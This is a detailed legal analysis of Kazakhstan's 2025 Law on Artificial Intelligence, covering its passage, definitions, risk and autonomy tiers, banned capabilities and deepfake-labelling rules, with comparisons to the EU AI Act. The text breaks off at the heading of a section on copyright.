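# Kazakhstan's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

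## How the law was drafted and passed

Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* is the country's general statute on AI. Its 31 articles define AI systems, classify them by risk and autonomy, ban several capabilities, require labels on some AI-made content and commit the state to supporting developers with data and computing power. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025 as Law No. 230-VIII, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. Parliament passed two companion laws with it. One amends other statutes on subjects from personal data to cash registers, and the other sets the fines by amending the Code of Administrative Offences.

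The law places most duties on the owner, who holds title to an AI system; the possessor (the English translation also says "holder"), who has actual control of it; and the user, who uses it for a task. If a software house licenses a credit-scoring program to a bank, the software house is the owner, the bank that runs the program is most naturally the possessor, and the loan officer who consults it is a user. The law defines only "user"; the other two terms come from the Civil Code. The Institute of Parliamentarism, a research body under the Presidential Administration, reviewed an early draft and complained that it gave owners and possessors identical rights and duties, so the distinction had no effect. The Institute's opinion, *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, proposed separating the two roles or dropping one, but Parliament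 did neither.

Parliament had two chambers when it considered the bill. The lower house, the Mazhilis, passed bills first, and the upper house, the Senate, could then send them to the president or return them with amendments. In 2026 a single chamber, the Kurultai, replaced both. In September 2025 Kazakhstan created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which supervises the law and writes much of its detail, including the criteria for deciding which IT products count as AI systems.

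The most relevant foreign law for comparison is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties by risk tier. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring; requires extensive testing and documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants; requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; and imposes almost no duties on most other systems. The Act came into force in August 2024 but applies in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It also bans "nudification" apps from 2 December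 2026. Kazakhstan's lighter duties for high-risk systems therefore took effect almost two years before most of the European ones will.

### From the president's speech to his signature

On 11 December 2024, Tokayev called for legislation to establish principles for the responsible use of AI, its ethics and the transparency of its development. The bill reached the Mazhilis on 5 February 2025, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. It came from the chamber's deputies rather than the government. Yerlan Koshanov, the chamber's speaker, said in Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to hold special parliamentary hearings on artificial intelligence* that the deputies had initiated it themselves, and The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Introduces AI Regulation Bill to Ensure Human Oversight* (2025) also described it as their draft.

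Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a Mazhilis deputy, led the working group. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Sets Stage for AI Regulation with New Draft Law* names other participants: the Atameken chamber of entrepreneurs, the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, National Information Technologies, two IT trade associations and Yandex Qazaqstan. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no consumer or human rights group. The article also quotes Sholpan Saimova, an official of the Institute of Parliamentarism, calling the EU AI Act "already a model for countries like Kazakhstan".

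The Mazhilis approved the bill in first reading on 14 May 2025 and in second reading on 24 September. Two days later, it held hearings on the opportunities and risks of AI, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Enacts AI Law, Parliament Weighs Opportunities and Risks*. The hearings probably came too late to influence the chamber's own text.

The Senate took up all three laws on 23 October. The transcript, *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы* (Senate of Kazakhstan, 2025), records six amendments to the AI law, three to the law on other statutes and seven to the law on fines. Prilepskaya's *Senate Returns AI Legislation to Majilis with 13 Amendments* gives a lower total. Nobody objected to any of the amendments. The law on fines needed two readings, which the senators held ten minutes apart so the committee could meet in between. The longest exchange, on deepfakes, produced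 no amendment. All three laws went back to the Mazhilis, which accepted every change on 29 October. Tokayev signed less than three weeks later, a little over nine months after the bill arrived in parliament.

The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia's First AI Law* describes the law as the region's first on AI, and the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan has repeated the claim. The claim is safest when limited to laws devoted to AI alone, because Kyrgyzstan has a Digital Code, and a general code can also regulate AI. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, by Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), two lawyers at the firm AEQUITAS, describes the law as the first specialised AI act in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that includes Russia. However, Russia passed a federal law in April 2020 that set up a special AI regime for Moscow, so Kazakhstan's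 law is better described as the first in the bloc to regulate AI across a whole country.

### Why AI and the AI system have separate definitions

An early version of the bill, the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы*, defined AI as an information and communication technology that can imitate or surpass human cognitive functions. The Institute of Parliamentarism objected that AI is a collection of methods, including machine learning, neural networks, language processing and computer vision, rather than a single technology. It suggested that Kazakhstan define AI as a set of technologies, and pointed to the Russian law's wording, "a complex of technological solutions".

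The drafters dropped "technology" but did not adopt the Institute's alternative. The signed law defines AI as a "functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans", with results that match or exceed those of human intellectual work. It defines an AI system separately, as an "object of informatization" (a regulated IT product) that runs on one or more AI models.

Senator Andrei Lukin asked on 23 October how this fitted with the existing Law on Informatization. Smyshlyayeva said the working group had long argued about the question. She considered AI a new kind of entity that no longer fits the notion of a technology, or even a set of technologies, and that could exist in biological as well as digital media. The group therefore deliberately left the definition of AI outside the legal relationships. Regulation starts with the AI system, and because a system is an object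 of informatization, the existing rules for the IT market apply to it without further drafting.

This drafting is quite neat, because no duty depends on what intelligence is and lawmakers can leave that question to others. Smyshlyayeva's biological AI, if anyone built it, would probably fall outside the law. But the definition of an AI model is still difficult to apply. The law defines a model as a software product for "specialized tasks" that can adapt to changing conditions and learn from accumulated experience. A general-purpose chatbot is hardly specialised, and many models stop learning once their developers release them. Read strictly, the definition could miss some of the systems that people worry about most. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by asking whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Under that Act, a system may adapt after release but does not have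 to. In Kazakhstan, the ministry's criteria will have to settle the doubtful cases.

### What the Senate changed

Readers can compare three versions of the bill: the early draft that the Institute reviewed; the text that the Mazhilis, the lower house, sent to the Senate, titled *Об искусственном интеллекте*; and the signed law.

| | Early draft | Mazhilis text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 28 articles, seven chapters | 31 articles, six chapters | 31 articles, six chapters |
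| Fully autonomous systems | Banned | Allowed, under special laws | Allowed, under special laws |
| If an owner finds a risk of a banned capability | Minimise damage | Minimise damage at once | Prevent and minimise damage at once |
| Liability insurance | Voluntary | Voluntary | As the laws provide |
| Works made with AI | Left to copyright legislation | No copyright without a human creative contribution | Copyright only with a human creative contribution |

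The larger changes came before the bill reached the Senate. The Senate's amendments changed only a few words each, but some were much more important than others.

The change to Article 18 is narrow. Owners and possessors who identify a risk that their system has one of the banned capabilities must act immediately, suspending the system if necessary. The Mazhilis text required them only to limit the damage, but they must now also try to prevent it. The same paragraph now protects the rights and freedoms of "individuals" instead of the interests of "citizens", which on its face includes foreigners.

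Article 24, on insurance, got the most attention in the press, and some of the coverage overstated the Senate's amendment. The senators deleted the words "on a voluntary basis", which Kupbayeva, in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*, described as introducing mandatory liability insurance. Insurance now follows "the laws" of Kazakhstan, so a later statute may make it compulsory, but this one obliges nobody to buy a policy. Dmitry Mun, the vice-minister responsible, told the senators that same day that compulsory cover for medium-risk systems would be premature, and that the ministry was considering it for high-risk systems in a further version of the law. The Mazhilis text referred to "legislation", which also covers ministerial orders, whereas the signed law refers to "laws", so a ministerial order would presumably not be enough to make insurance compulsory.

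The senators changed Article 23, on authorship, from a negative rule to a positive one. The two wordings would probably give the same result for any work, although the new one presents the human contribution as something to be shown.

### Chapters and principles

In the signed law, Articles 1 to 11 contain general provisions, Articles 12 to 14 set out the powers of state bodies, and Articles 15 and 16 cover the rights and duties of owners, possessors and users. Articles 17 to 24 set the rules for AI systems, Articles 25 to 27 cover the national platform and data libraries, and Articles 28 to 31 contain the final provisions. Most of what a company needs to know is in Articles 15 to 24.

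Article 4 lists seven principles, and Articles 5 to 11 take them one at a time:

- legality
- fairness and equality
- transparency and explainability
- responsibility and accountability
- the priority of human well-being and free will
- data protection and privacy
- safety and security

Some of these are closer to rules than to principles. Article 6 forbids discrimination on a long list of grounds that ends with "any other circumstances". Article 8 obliges owners, possessors and users to keep continuous control over a system. The Institute had objected to an earlier wording because, it argued, an ordinary user can change a few settings but cannot supervise an algorithm. The signed version limits each party's control to what its role allows. Other provisions set standards that no one can meet. For example, no developer of a learning system could honestly promise that it is safe enough to exclude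 "the possibility of unforeseen consequences", as Article 11 requires.

### The platform, computing power and data

Article 3 sets the goals of regulation as developing AI and encouraging its adoption, and lists transparency and security below them, as tasks. The law promotes AI mainly through the national AI platform, a state-backed environment where developers can build, train and test models for a limited period. The platform's operator also rents out or grants computing power under rules that the ministry approves. The ministry decides who gets priority, taking into account a government list of favoured economic sectors.

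The Institute of Parliamentarism could not tell from the early draft whether the platform was a workshop for government agencies, a supervisor of AI systems, or a support service for everybody. It feared that private companies, and even people who use ChatGPT, might have to register with the platform. The signed law kept the definition largely unchanged despite the complaint, but the surrounding articles provide most of the clarification. The ministry is responsible for supervision, individuals and companies may use the platform alongside state bodies, and no article requires anyone to register a system there.

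The second form of support is the data library, a structured or grouped collection of data suitable for training models. State bodies must form such libraries and give the platform's operator access to data, although the special state bodies, which include the security services, are exempt. Private owners may also create and distribute libraries, and may ask how a model trained on their data works to the extent needed to check that the developer kept to the agreed terms. One sentence in Article 27 provides that training takes place on libraries that data owners or holders have supplied for purposes fixed in advance. Taken literally, this would rule out training on text collected from the open web, even though Article 23 plainly contemplates such training. The sentence probably applies only to libraries supplied under the same chapter of the law, but the law does not state that limit.

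Several senators doubted that the data available for AI was good enough. Zakirzhan Kuziyev said that agencies publish contradictory statistics and that a model given false figures will produce false answers. Mun replied that agency heads are personally responsible for the data they provide and that data auditors check the databases. He also said that the ministry and state bodies had built more than ten AI assistants, which answered correctly 80 to 85 percent of the time, and that 150 service-centre staff had supplied questions and corrections for the one on public services. Ali Bektayev said that 81 percent of data was digitised in education, 33 percent in energy and 2 percent in science. Suindik Aldashev, who supported the bill, warned of an electricity shortfall, which was 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and was expected to reach 5 billion in 2025. The law provides for allocating computing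 time but can do little to improve the data or the electricity supply.

### The Digital Code

The Institute's most basic objection was to having a separate AI law. Kazakhstan was already drafting a Digital Code to hold the common rules for the whole digital environment. The Institute argued that AI is software used in every sector and has no sphere of its own, so its rules belonged in the Code, or at least in one act with common principles. It also argued that the draft left its relation to the Code unclear.

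Parliament kept the separate law, and the signed text does not mention the Code. Tokayev signed the Code on 9 January 2026, nine days before the AI law took effect. The Code came into force on 11 July according to Mondaq (2026), or 12 July according to Moore Kazakhstan. The two laws overlap. Moore Kazakhstan lists the use of AI among the Code's subjects, and the Prime Minister's office says the Code sets ethical limits for neural networks. A code normally outranks an ordinary law in Kazakhstan, so the Code should prevail in a conflict, but the Institute's question about how the two fit together is still fair.

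According to notes in the official Kazakh version of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Law No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026 amends three passages of the AI law: the definition of an AI system, the ministry's power to set criteria for AI systems, and the paragraph on risk levels. This appears to be the wide-ranging law on digitalisation, personal data and road traffic that Baker McKenzie (2026) describes. The bill was much narrower at first, and its title until May concerned road safety and driver training, according to the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасының кейбір заңнамалық актілеріне цифрландыру, дербес деректерді қорғау* (2026). All three amended passages contain the term "object of informatization", which comes from the older Law on Informatization. The amendments are most likely meant to bring that term into line with the Code.

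## Risk levels, autonomy levels and banned systems

Article 17 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's AI law sorts systems by risk and again by autonomy, and lists seven capabilities that no system in the country may have. The risk level depends on what could follow if the system failed or stopped working:

- Minimal risk: the effect on users would be minimal.
- Medium risk: users' work could become less efficient and effective, and someone could suffer material damage or "moral harm", the legal term for distress and other non-financial injury.
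- High risk: the result could be a social or man-made emergency, or serious damage to defence, security, international relations, the economy or one of its sectors, users, infrastructure or people's lives.

The owner or possessor chooses the level, following the state's rules for classifying IT products. The AI law does not require any outside body to confirm the choice, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements over the level, for example between a software company and the bank that runs its product. These definitions are from the law as signed, before the June 2026 amendments.

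Companies in both Kazakhstan and the EU make the first judgement about the risk level of their own products. A Kazakh company has to forecast the consequences of a breakdown, while a European company checks its product against a list of uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services. A system built for a listed use is normally high-risk, whatever would happen if it failed. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

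### Two cases: credit scoring and the power grid

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, runs without a fault, and gives women lower scores than men with the same finances. In the EU the model is high-risk, because Annex III lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness. In Kazakhstan, the bank has to classify the model by what would happen if it stopped working. Loan officers would go back to assessing applications by hand, and the bank would lose time and some business, so the model is medium-risk. The discrimination doesn't affect the classification, because it happens while the model is working.

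The Russian text of Kazakhstan's law uses *narushenie* for "disruption". The word can also mean "malfunction", so a lawyer could counter that a biased model is malfunctioning. I don't think the word covers a biased model that does exactly what the bank built it to do.

A very large lender's model might still be classified as high risk if an outage would hurt the whole banking sector, but the model's fairness would not affect that classification.

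Article 6 forbids the bank to discriminate, and White & Case's *AI Watch* notes that the Digital Code does too. Once the EU's postponed high-risk duties apply, a provider there will have to examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the system for human oversight before selling it. Kazakhstan instead relies on a general duty to manage risk.

Both laws classify a program that controls a power grid as high-risk. In Kazakhstan, it qualifies because its failure could black out a city, which is a man-made emergency. In the EU Act, Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property, so for infrastructure the European test also depends on the consequences of failure.

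The tests give different results for systems that cause harm by operating rather than by failing. A recruitment filter that rejects older applicants could shut down without causing an emergency, and so could a chatbot that gives sound advice on breaking into a computer network. Kazakhstan's test seems to come from IT regulation, where the main worry is outages. It suits power grids and payment systems much better than software that assesses people.

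The high-risk label also has less legal effect than it does in Europe. High-risk systems that belong to critical information infrastructure, or that feed the state's electronic records, must meet the security requirements for state systems. Documentation requirements increase with a system's impact, and one of the fines applies only to high-risk systems. According to White & Case, many high-risk systems will also count as "critically important digital objects" under the Digital Code. That category includes systems whose disruption leads to unlawful processing of restricted personal data, so a bank's scoring system could face the Code's security duties even if it is rated medium-risk.

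### Autonomy levels

A system's autonomy level depends on how much control a person has over its decisions. A low-autonomy system produces recommendations, forecasts or options, and a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes the decision, but a person can correct or cancel it. In a high-autonomy system, correction is "completely excluded or technically impossible". The credit model is low-autonomy if it advises a loan officer, and medium-autonomy if it rejects applicants automatically but the officer can reverse the rejection.

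It is less obvious who the "person" is. The law firm GRATA International argues in Chambers' *Digital Compliance 2026* that it must be someone on the owner's side. GRATA says an online shop would make a fundamental error if it called its recommendation feed low-autonomy because the shopper decides what to buy, since no employee can check a feed that the software assembles in milliseconds. GRATA's reading is the more sensible one, because otherwise almost anything that ends in a human click would be low-autonomy. But the question matters less than the article suggests. The bans in Article 17 apply at every autonomy level, although GRATA describes them as aimed mainly at high-autonomy systems, and the AI law attaches no separate duties to low or medium autonomy.

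Only the high-autonomy level has a consequence, which Parliament has left to other laws. Law No. 326-VIII of June 2026 is a likely place for the first such rules because it also covers unmanned systems, according to a post on the website of Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology hub. A driverless taxi may not count as high-autonomy, though, because the AI law does not specify how to apply the test. If a remote operator can stop the car, a person can still correct it, which makes the taxi medium-autonomy. But if the test applies to each decision, such as a sudden swerve, the taxi is high-autonomy because nobody can reverse the decision in time.

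The EU Act has no autonomy levels, but it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override or stop them. This would rule out a high-risk system that nobody can correct, much as Kazakhstan's early draft would have done.

Article 17 also sorts systems into open, closed and local. Anyone may use and modify an open system's architecture and parameters under the user agreement. Closed systems restrict access to theirs, and local systems train and run without a connection to public networks. The categories overlap, since a ministry could run an open model on its own isolated servers. The rules for confidential data are also in tension, because one sentence allows open systems to process legally restricted data if they comply with the informatization laws, while another assigns such data to local systems.

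### Risk management, trusted lists and audits

Article 18 requires owners and possessors to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must:

1. identify and analyse known and predictable risks of the system's intended use;
2. assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse;
3. adopt targeted measures to prevent or remove those risks;
4. update the work at least once a year.

The first three steps follow Article 9 of the EU Act almost phrase by phrase, but Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, while Article 18 has no such limit. Read literally, Article 18 requires the owner of a spam filter to review its risks every year. This is the clearest case of Kazakhstan widening a rule it borrowed from the EU, though a small firm will probably satisfy it with a short document.

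Under Article 19, the state body for each sector publishes a trusted list of high-risk systems that it considers trustworthy, to build confidence and spread good practice. Only high-risk systems can be listed, so even a carefully developed medium-risk product is ineligible. The law provides no benefit from listing beyond publicity.

Lawyers disagree about whether audits are compulsory. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that the law requires audits for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. White & Case link the audit to an application for a trusted list, as do Vakhidov & Partners in their summary for The Legal 500. AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* describes the lists as voluntary.

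The law's text supports White & Case's reading. Article 19 requires an audit from owners and possessors who apply for listing, and Article 20 explains how to carry out an audit but does not require one from anyone else. The law does not forbid a company from running an unlisted high-risk system. Khamidullina and Greshnikov are still partly right about the result, because the Digital Code imposes cybersecurity and audit duties on critically important objects. The grid operator will therefore face compulsory checks under the Code rather than under the AI law.

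An audit under Article 20 follows the existing rules for information systems, and the auditor works under a contract with the client. The auditor must also assess the quality and legality of the training data and look for banned capabilities. Neither check requires a test for discrimination, so the bank's model could pass unless its training data were poor enough for the auditor to notice the problem. The EU does not require an outside audit of every high-risk system either. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance, but must do so before the product reaches the market.

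### The seven banned capabilities

Article 17 bans the "creation and operation" of systems that possess any of seven capabilities. Article 5 of the EU Act instead bans selling a system, putting it into service or using it for a listed purpose. The difference matters for general-purpose models. Many chatbots can guess a person's mood from a photograph, so a strict reader could say that they possess a banned capability even if nobody uses it. Regulators will presumably consider a system's purpose, but the law does not require them to.

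| Capability | Kazakhstan, Article 17 | EU, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Methods that distort behaviour and limit informed choice, or force potentially harmful decisions | Similar methods, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Any vulnerability, if the aim is to harm or endanger the person | Age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm is reasonably likely |
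| Social scoring | Banned unless laws provide otherwise | Banned if it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context treatment |
| Unlawful use of personal data | Banned | No equivalent in Article 5; data protection law applies |
| Biometric classification | Banned if the purpose is discrimination | Banned for inferring listed traits, whatever the purpose |
| Emotion recognition | Banned without consent, unless laws provide otherwise | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
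| Unlawful output | Banned | No general equivalent |

Kazakhstan's ban on manipulation is wider than the EU's. Its first half requires no harm, only distorted behaviour and a reduced ability to decide, so it could cover some targeted advertising. Kazakhstan's ban on exploiting vulnerability is narrower in one respect, because it depends on an aim to harm, while the EU's also covers harmful effects. A gambling app that targets addicts for their money may not be intended to harm them, so it could escape the Kazakh ban.

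Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring uses almost the same wording as the EU's but leaves out the EU's condition about unfair treatment. It therefore covers any assessment of people over a period of time that relies on their behaviour or their known, assumed or predicted characteristics, which includes ordinary credit scoring. The bank's model could therefore be medium-risk under one paragraph and prohibited under another, unless a law on lending or credit histories authorises it. Unicase's *Kazakhstan's First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026* lists "any form of social scoring" among the prohibited practices, but omits the exception for scoring authorised by law, which makes the ban workable.

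*Bridging the Gap*, an academic comparison of the two laws, criticises these exceptions, arguing that a prohibition should apply directly and that departmental regulations could weaken the bans on scoring and emotion recognition. The worry about regulations looks misplaced, because the AI law allows exceptions only in "laws", which ministries cannot pass. The argument for direct prohibition is stronger, because Parliament can authorise a state scoring scheme by ordinary statute, and the AI law does not limit what such a statute may allow.

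The ban on unlawful data processing adds no new standard for handling data, but it means that a breach of the personal data law can make the whole system prohibited, and the owner must then act at once under Article 18. The biometric ban is weakened by its closing words, which require a discriminatory purpose. A company that infers ethnicity from faces can say that it wants the information for marketing statistics, and someone would have to show that its purpose was discriminatory, whereas in the EU the inference is enough for the ban to apply.

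Kazakhstan bans emotion recognition without the person's consent, while the EU bans it at work and in schools even with consent. A Kazakh employer may therefore monitor the mood of staff who have signed a consent form, which few employees can comfortably refuse to do. Outside work and schools, Kazakhstan is stricter. A shop there needs customers' consent to read emotions from their faces, whereas the EU treats the same system as high-risk and requires the shop to tell customers about it. The EU definition covers only systems that use biometric data. The Kazakh ban does not mention such data, so it could also cover software that detects anger in the text of an email.

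The seventh ban covers creating and distributing output that Kazakhstan's other laws prohibit, so it will grow whenever Parliament prohibits another kind of content. The capability test is least practical for this ban, because almost any image or text generator can produce something illegal. The EU has preferred to name specific content. Its new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Kazakhstan's ban should cover images of children, which criminal law already prohibits. Apps that make fake nudes of adults are a harder case. Some other law must first prohibit the images, and because the ban refers to creation "and" distribution, it may not cover an app that only creates them.

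*Bridging the Gap* also points out that Kazakhstan has no ban on predictive policing. The EU prohibits using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Kazakhstan's social-scoring ban partly fills this gap because it prohibits software that rates individuals over time by their predicted characteristics, until a law allows it.

### Scraping and face recognition in public

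The companion law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), added two further rules to the personal data statute. *Bridging the Gap* covers neither because it compares only the AI law with the EU Act.

One provision prohibits building or expanding databases by scraping personal data from public sources. English versions describe the prohibited scraping differently. A translation of the companion law has "inappropriate extraction", while Khamidullina and Greshnikov write "non-targeted". The second wording is close to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans untargeted scraping of facial images to build face-recognition databases, but Kazakhstan's rule covers all kinds of personal data and databases. It would stop a company from scraping profile photographs to identify strangers, and it might also stop a developer from collecting web pages full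 of names to train a language model.

The other rule covers technology that collects biometric data and identifies people in public places. Anyone who uses it without a person's consent must do so to protect the constitutional order, public order, human rights and freedoms, or public health and morals. The EU restricts live face recognition by police to a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve each use beforehand. Kazakhstan's rule has the advantage of applying to private companies as well as the police, but it requires no prior approval, and "public order" could justify most police surveillance.

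The police already use face recognition on a large scale. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan's AI integration in criminal justice* reports that the Safe City camera system helped identify and detain more than 500 wanted people between June 2024 and June 2025. Kazakhstan has also banned clothing that interferes with face recognition in public, with medical and professional exceptions but no religious one. Civil society groups have raised human rights concerns about the system, which the new rule would probably leave unchanged.

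According to Baker McKenzie, the personal data law has also listed facial images as personal identifiers since 25 August 2026, along with face templates from which software can reconstruct the original. Operators that handle biometric data move up one size category and have stricter duties. In Astana Hub's example, an operator with a database of 8,000 people would normally be small, but is medium-sized if the database contains biometrics.

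### A copy, a lighter version or a different design?

Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider the bans "broadly consistent" with European regulation. That description is fair for the bans' subjects but less so for their conditions. Kazakhstan dropped the harm threshold from one ban, added a consent condition to another and required a discriminatory purpose in a third.

Rustembekova and Zhagalov (2026) go further in *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, writing that Kazakhstan's risk-based model "largely replicates the European paradigm". Article 18 and much of the list of bans support this, but the risk levels do not, because the two laws use different criteria and classify the bank's model differently. The trade site Global CIO calls the law a hybrid that takes human rights protection from the EU without excessive bureaucracy. But the omitted bureaucracy includes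 the advance checks that might have caught the biased model, so Kazakhstan has given up some of the protection too.

Rustembekova and Zhagalov draw on the work of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which has published a briefing on the framework. They describe Kazakhstan's rules as modelled on the EU Act but considerably more general and less developed, and warn that leaving the details to later regulations may reduce transparency and public participation. Classification, documentation, audits and high autonomy do all depend on rules outside the AI law. White & Case report that the ministry approved its criteria for identifying AI systems on 1 April 2026, more than two months after the duties that depend on them took effect.

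## Labelling AI-made content, and copyright

Article 21 of Kazakhstan's AI law sets two disclosure duties that apply at every risk level, even to a minimal-risk photo app. Users must be told when goods, works or services are produced or provided with AI. Synthetic results, roughly what most people call deepfakes, may circulate only with a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can perceive.

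The duty about goods and services is one sentence long and hard to apply. It does not say who must inform users, and elsewhere in the law a "user" is a person who uses an AI system for a task. On a strict reading, that includes a customer who types questions into a bank's chatbot, but a shop owes no notice to a customer who buys a jumper with an AI-designed pattern. Parliament probably meant to cover both customers. Article 7 uses "user" for people about whom a system makes decisions, which suggests that the drafters used the word loosely.

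Synthetic results must carry both a warning and a machine-readable mark. The warning can be visual or take another form, but it must be easy to perceive, which rules out pale grey text in a corner or a caption that flashes past. A radio clip would presumably need a spoken warning. The machine-readable mark is for software. For example, data inside a video file could let a social network recognise the video as AI-made and add its own notice.

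### Consumer goods and the media

Kazakhstan's companion law added a rule to each of two other statutes. Under the consumer protection law, sellers, manufacturers and contractors must tell consumers about the possible risks and safe use of goods and services that contain AI components or were produced by an AI system. They can do this in the documents, on the packaging or in any other way customary for the product. The rule specifies who must inform whom, but it concerns safety rather than the mere use of AI. It makes sense for a robot vacuum cleaner that might fall down the stairs, but the publisher of an AI-translated novel would have difficulty identifying a risk to disclose.

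The mass media law now allows AI-made media products to be distributed only with the information that the AI law requires. This rule applies to newspapers and broadcasters whether or not they own the AI system, but it does not require an additional label. An AI-written football report with the correct score does not need a deepfake label, because it does not simulate a person or an invented event. Whether readers must be told that AI wrote it depends on whether they are "users" of a service.

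At the Astana Media Week forum in October 2026, participants discussed a proposal to put a special mark on news prepared with AI. Kanat Iskakov, the first vice-minister of culture and information, supported it and called for common principles for newsrooms, according to Astana TV's *ЖИ жазған жаңалыққа арнайы белгі қойылуы мүмкін* (2026). The proposal suggests that newsrooms do not yet label every AI-written article and that officials do not consider the existing rules sufficient.

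### Which content needs a label

Content is a synthetic result under the law only if an AI system created or altered it and it simulates either a person's appearance, voice or behaviour or an event that never happened. Several summaries omit the second condition. Unicase writes that any image, video, recording or text made or modified with AI needs both a marker and a disclosure. AIPPI applies both requirements to AI-generated products and services, and the advisory firm EY describes synthetic results as "deepfakes, generated content". A company that followed these summaries would label far more than the law requires.

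The advice is closer to the EU's rules. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI generators to put a machine-readable mark on almost everything their systems generate, as far as technically feasible, but requires visible disclosure mainly for deepfakes. Kazakhstan requires both kinds of label for the same, narrower class of content.

| Example | Kazakhstan: mark and warning | EU: machine-readable mark | EU: visible disclosure |
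|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement with an actor's cloned voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI-written description of a kettle | No | Yes | No |
| AI drawing of a dragon | Probably not | Yes | No |

A cloned voice clearly meets Kazakhstan's definition of a deepfake, even if the advertiser has the actor's permission and the audience would not be fooled. It is less clear whether the definition covers a voice that sounds human but belongs to nobody. The EU's definition requires a resemblance to something that exists, whereas Kazakhstan's refers only to "an individual", which could mean any human being.

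The kettle description does not imitate a person or report an event. But if the shop also has AI write a positive review from an invented customer, the review needs a label because it simulates a person's behaviour and a purchase that did not happen.

It is less certain whether the labelling duty covers a drawing of a dragon burning down Almaty. This is an event that did not occur, so a literal reading of the words about events could extend the duty to nearly all AI-made fiction. The word "simulating" suggests a narrower reading, in which the content has to pass for a record of something real. Realistic footage of Almaty on fire would meet that test, with or without a dragon, but a drawing would not. If the artist sells prints of the drawing, the separate duty about AI-made goods may still require a notice to buyers.

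The EU also makes allowances that Kazakhstan does not. In Kazakhstan, a satirical video of a minister needs the same mark and warning as a fraudulent one. Under EU rules, creators of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes need only disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no notice in the EU if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

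### Who labels a clip made with a foreign tool

Suppose a student in Shymkent uses an American website to make a video of a famous singer confessing to theft, then posts it without a label. Article 21 allows distribution only with a mark and a warning, so the video should not be online unlabelled. But the article makes the system's owner or possessor responsible for informing users, and the American company is both, since it holds title to the system and controls it. The student is a user, and the law's list of users' duties covers access rights and safety rules but does not mention labels.

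The company may have no office in Kazakhstan, and the AI law does not require it to appoint a representative there. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that the law does not clearly distinguish multinational suppliers such as OpenAI from local integrators and Kazakh owners. The law also does not define a developer or distributor. The social network that carries the video does not own the generator either. The labelling duty therefore falls on a company that may never see the video, while the student who chose its subject and posted it has no clear duty under this article. Fines for missing labels likewise fall on the company and not clearly on the student, who could still face criminal liability for a harmful deepfake.

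If the student instead runs an open model on a home computer, the student controls the system and is most naturally its possessor, with a duty to label. A business that makes advertisements through an online account is in much the same position as the student using the website, but would be wise to label them anyway. The position of a television channel that broadcasts the video is clearer, because the mass media law applies to distribution.

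The EU AI Act does not require the student to disclose the deepfake either, because its disclosure rule applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI systems for personal, non-professional purposes. However, the Act covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, and they must build the machine-readable mark into the output. A platform could detect that the video was AI-made even if the student said nothing.

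### The rules for machine-readable forms

Article 22 leaves the technical standard for machine-readable forms to the ministry. It requires only that software be able to recognise the relevant "conditions" automatically and without ambiguity. The word "conditions" fits a copyright owner's terms better than a label on a video, but the forms carry labels for synthetic results as well as authors' refusals of AI training and the name of whoever compiled a data library.

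The ministry approved its rules for developing, using and distributing these forms on 15 April 2026, almost three months after the labelling duty took effect. A White & Case overview written before the Digital Code took effect in July listed the order as adopted but not in force. Companies therefore had to apply machine-readable marks without an official format during the law's first months. They could use an industry standard for recording a file's origin, but they could not be sure the ministry would later accept it.

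Kazakhstan's labelling duty took effect more than six months before the EU's. The EU's transparency rules for deepfakes and other AI content started to apply on 2 August 2026, as Kazpravda.kz reported in *В Евросоюзе ввели обязательную маркировку ИИ-контента* (2026). The Digital Omnibus gave providers of generators already on the market longer to add machine-readable marks, apparently until 2 December 2026.

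### When a work made with AI has copyright

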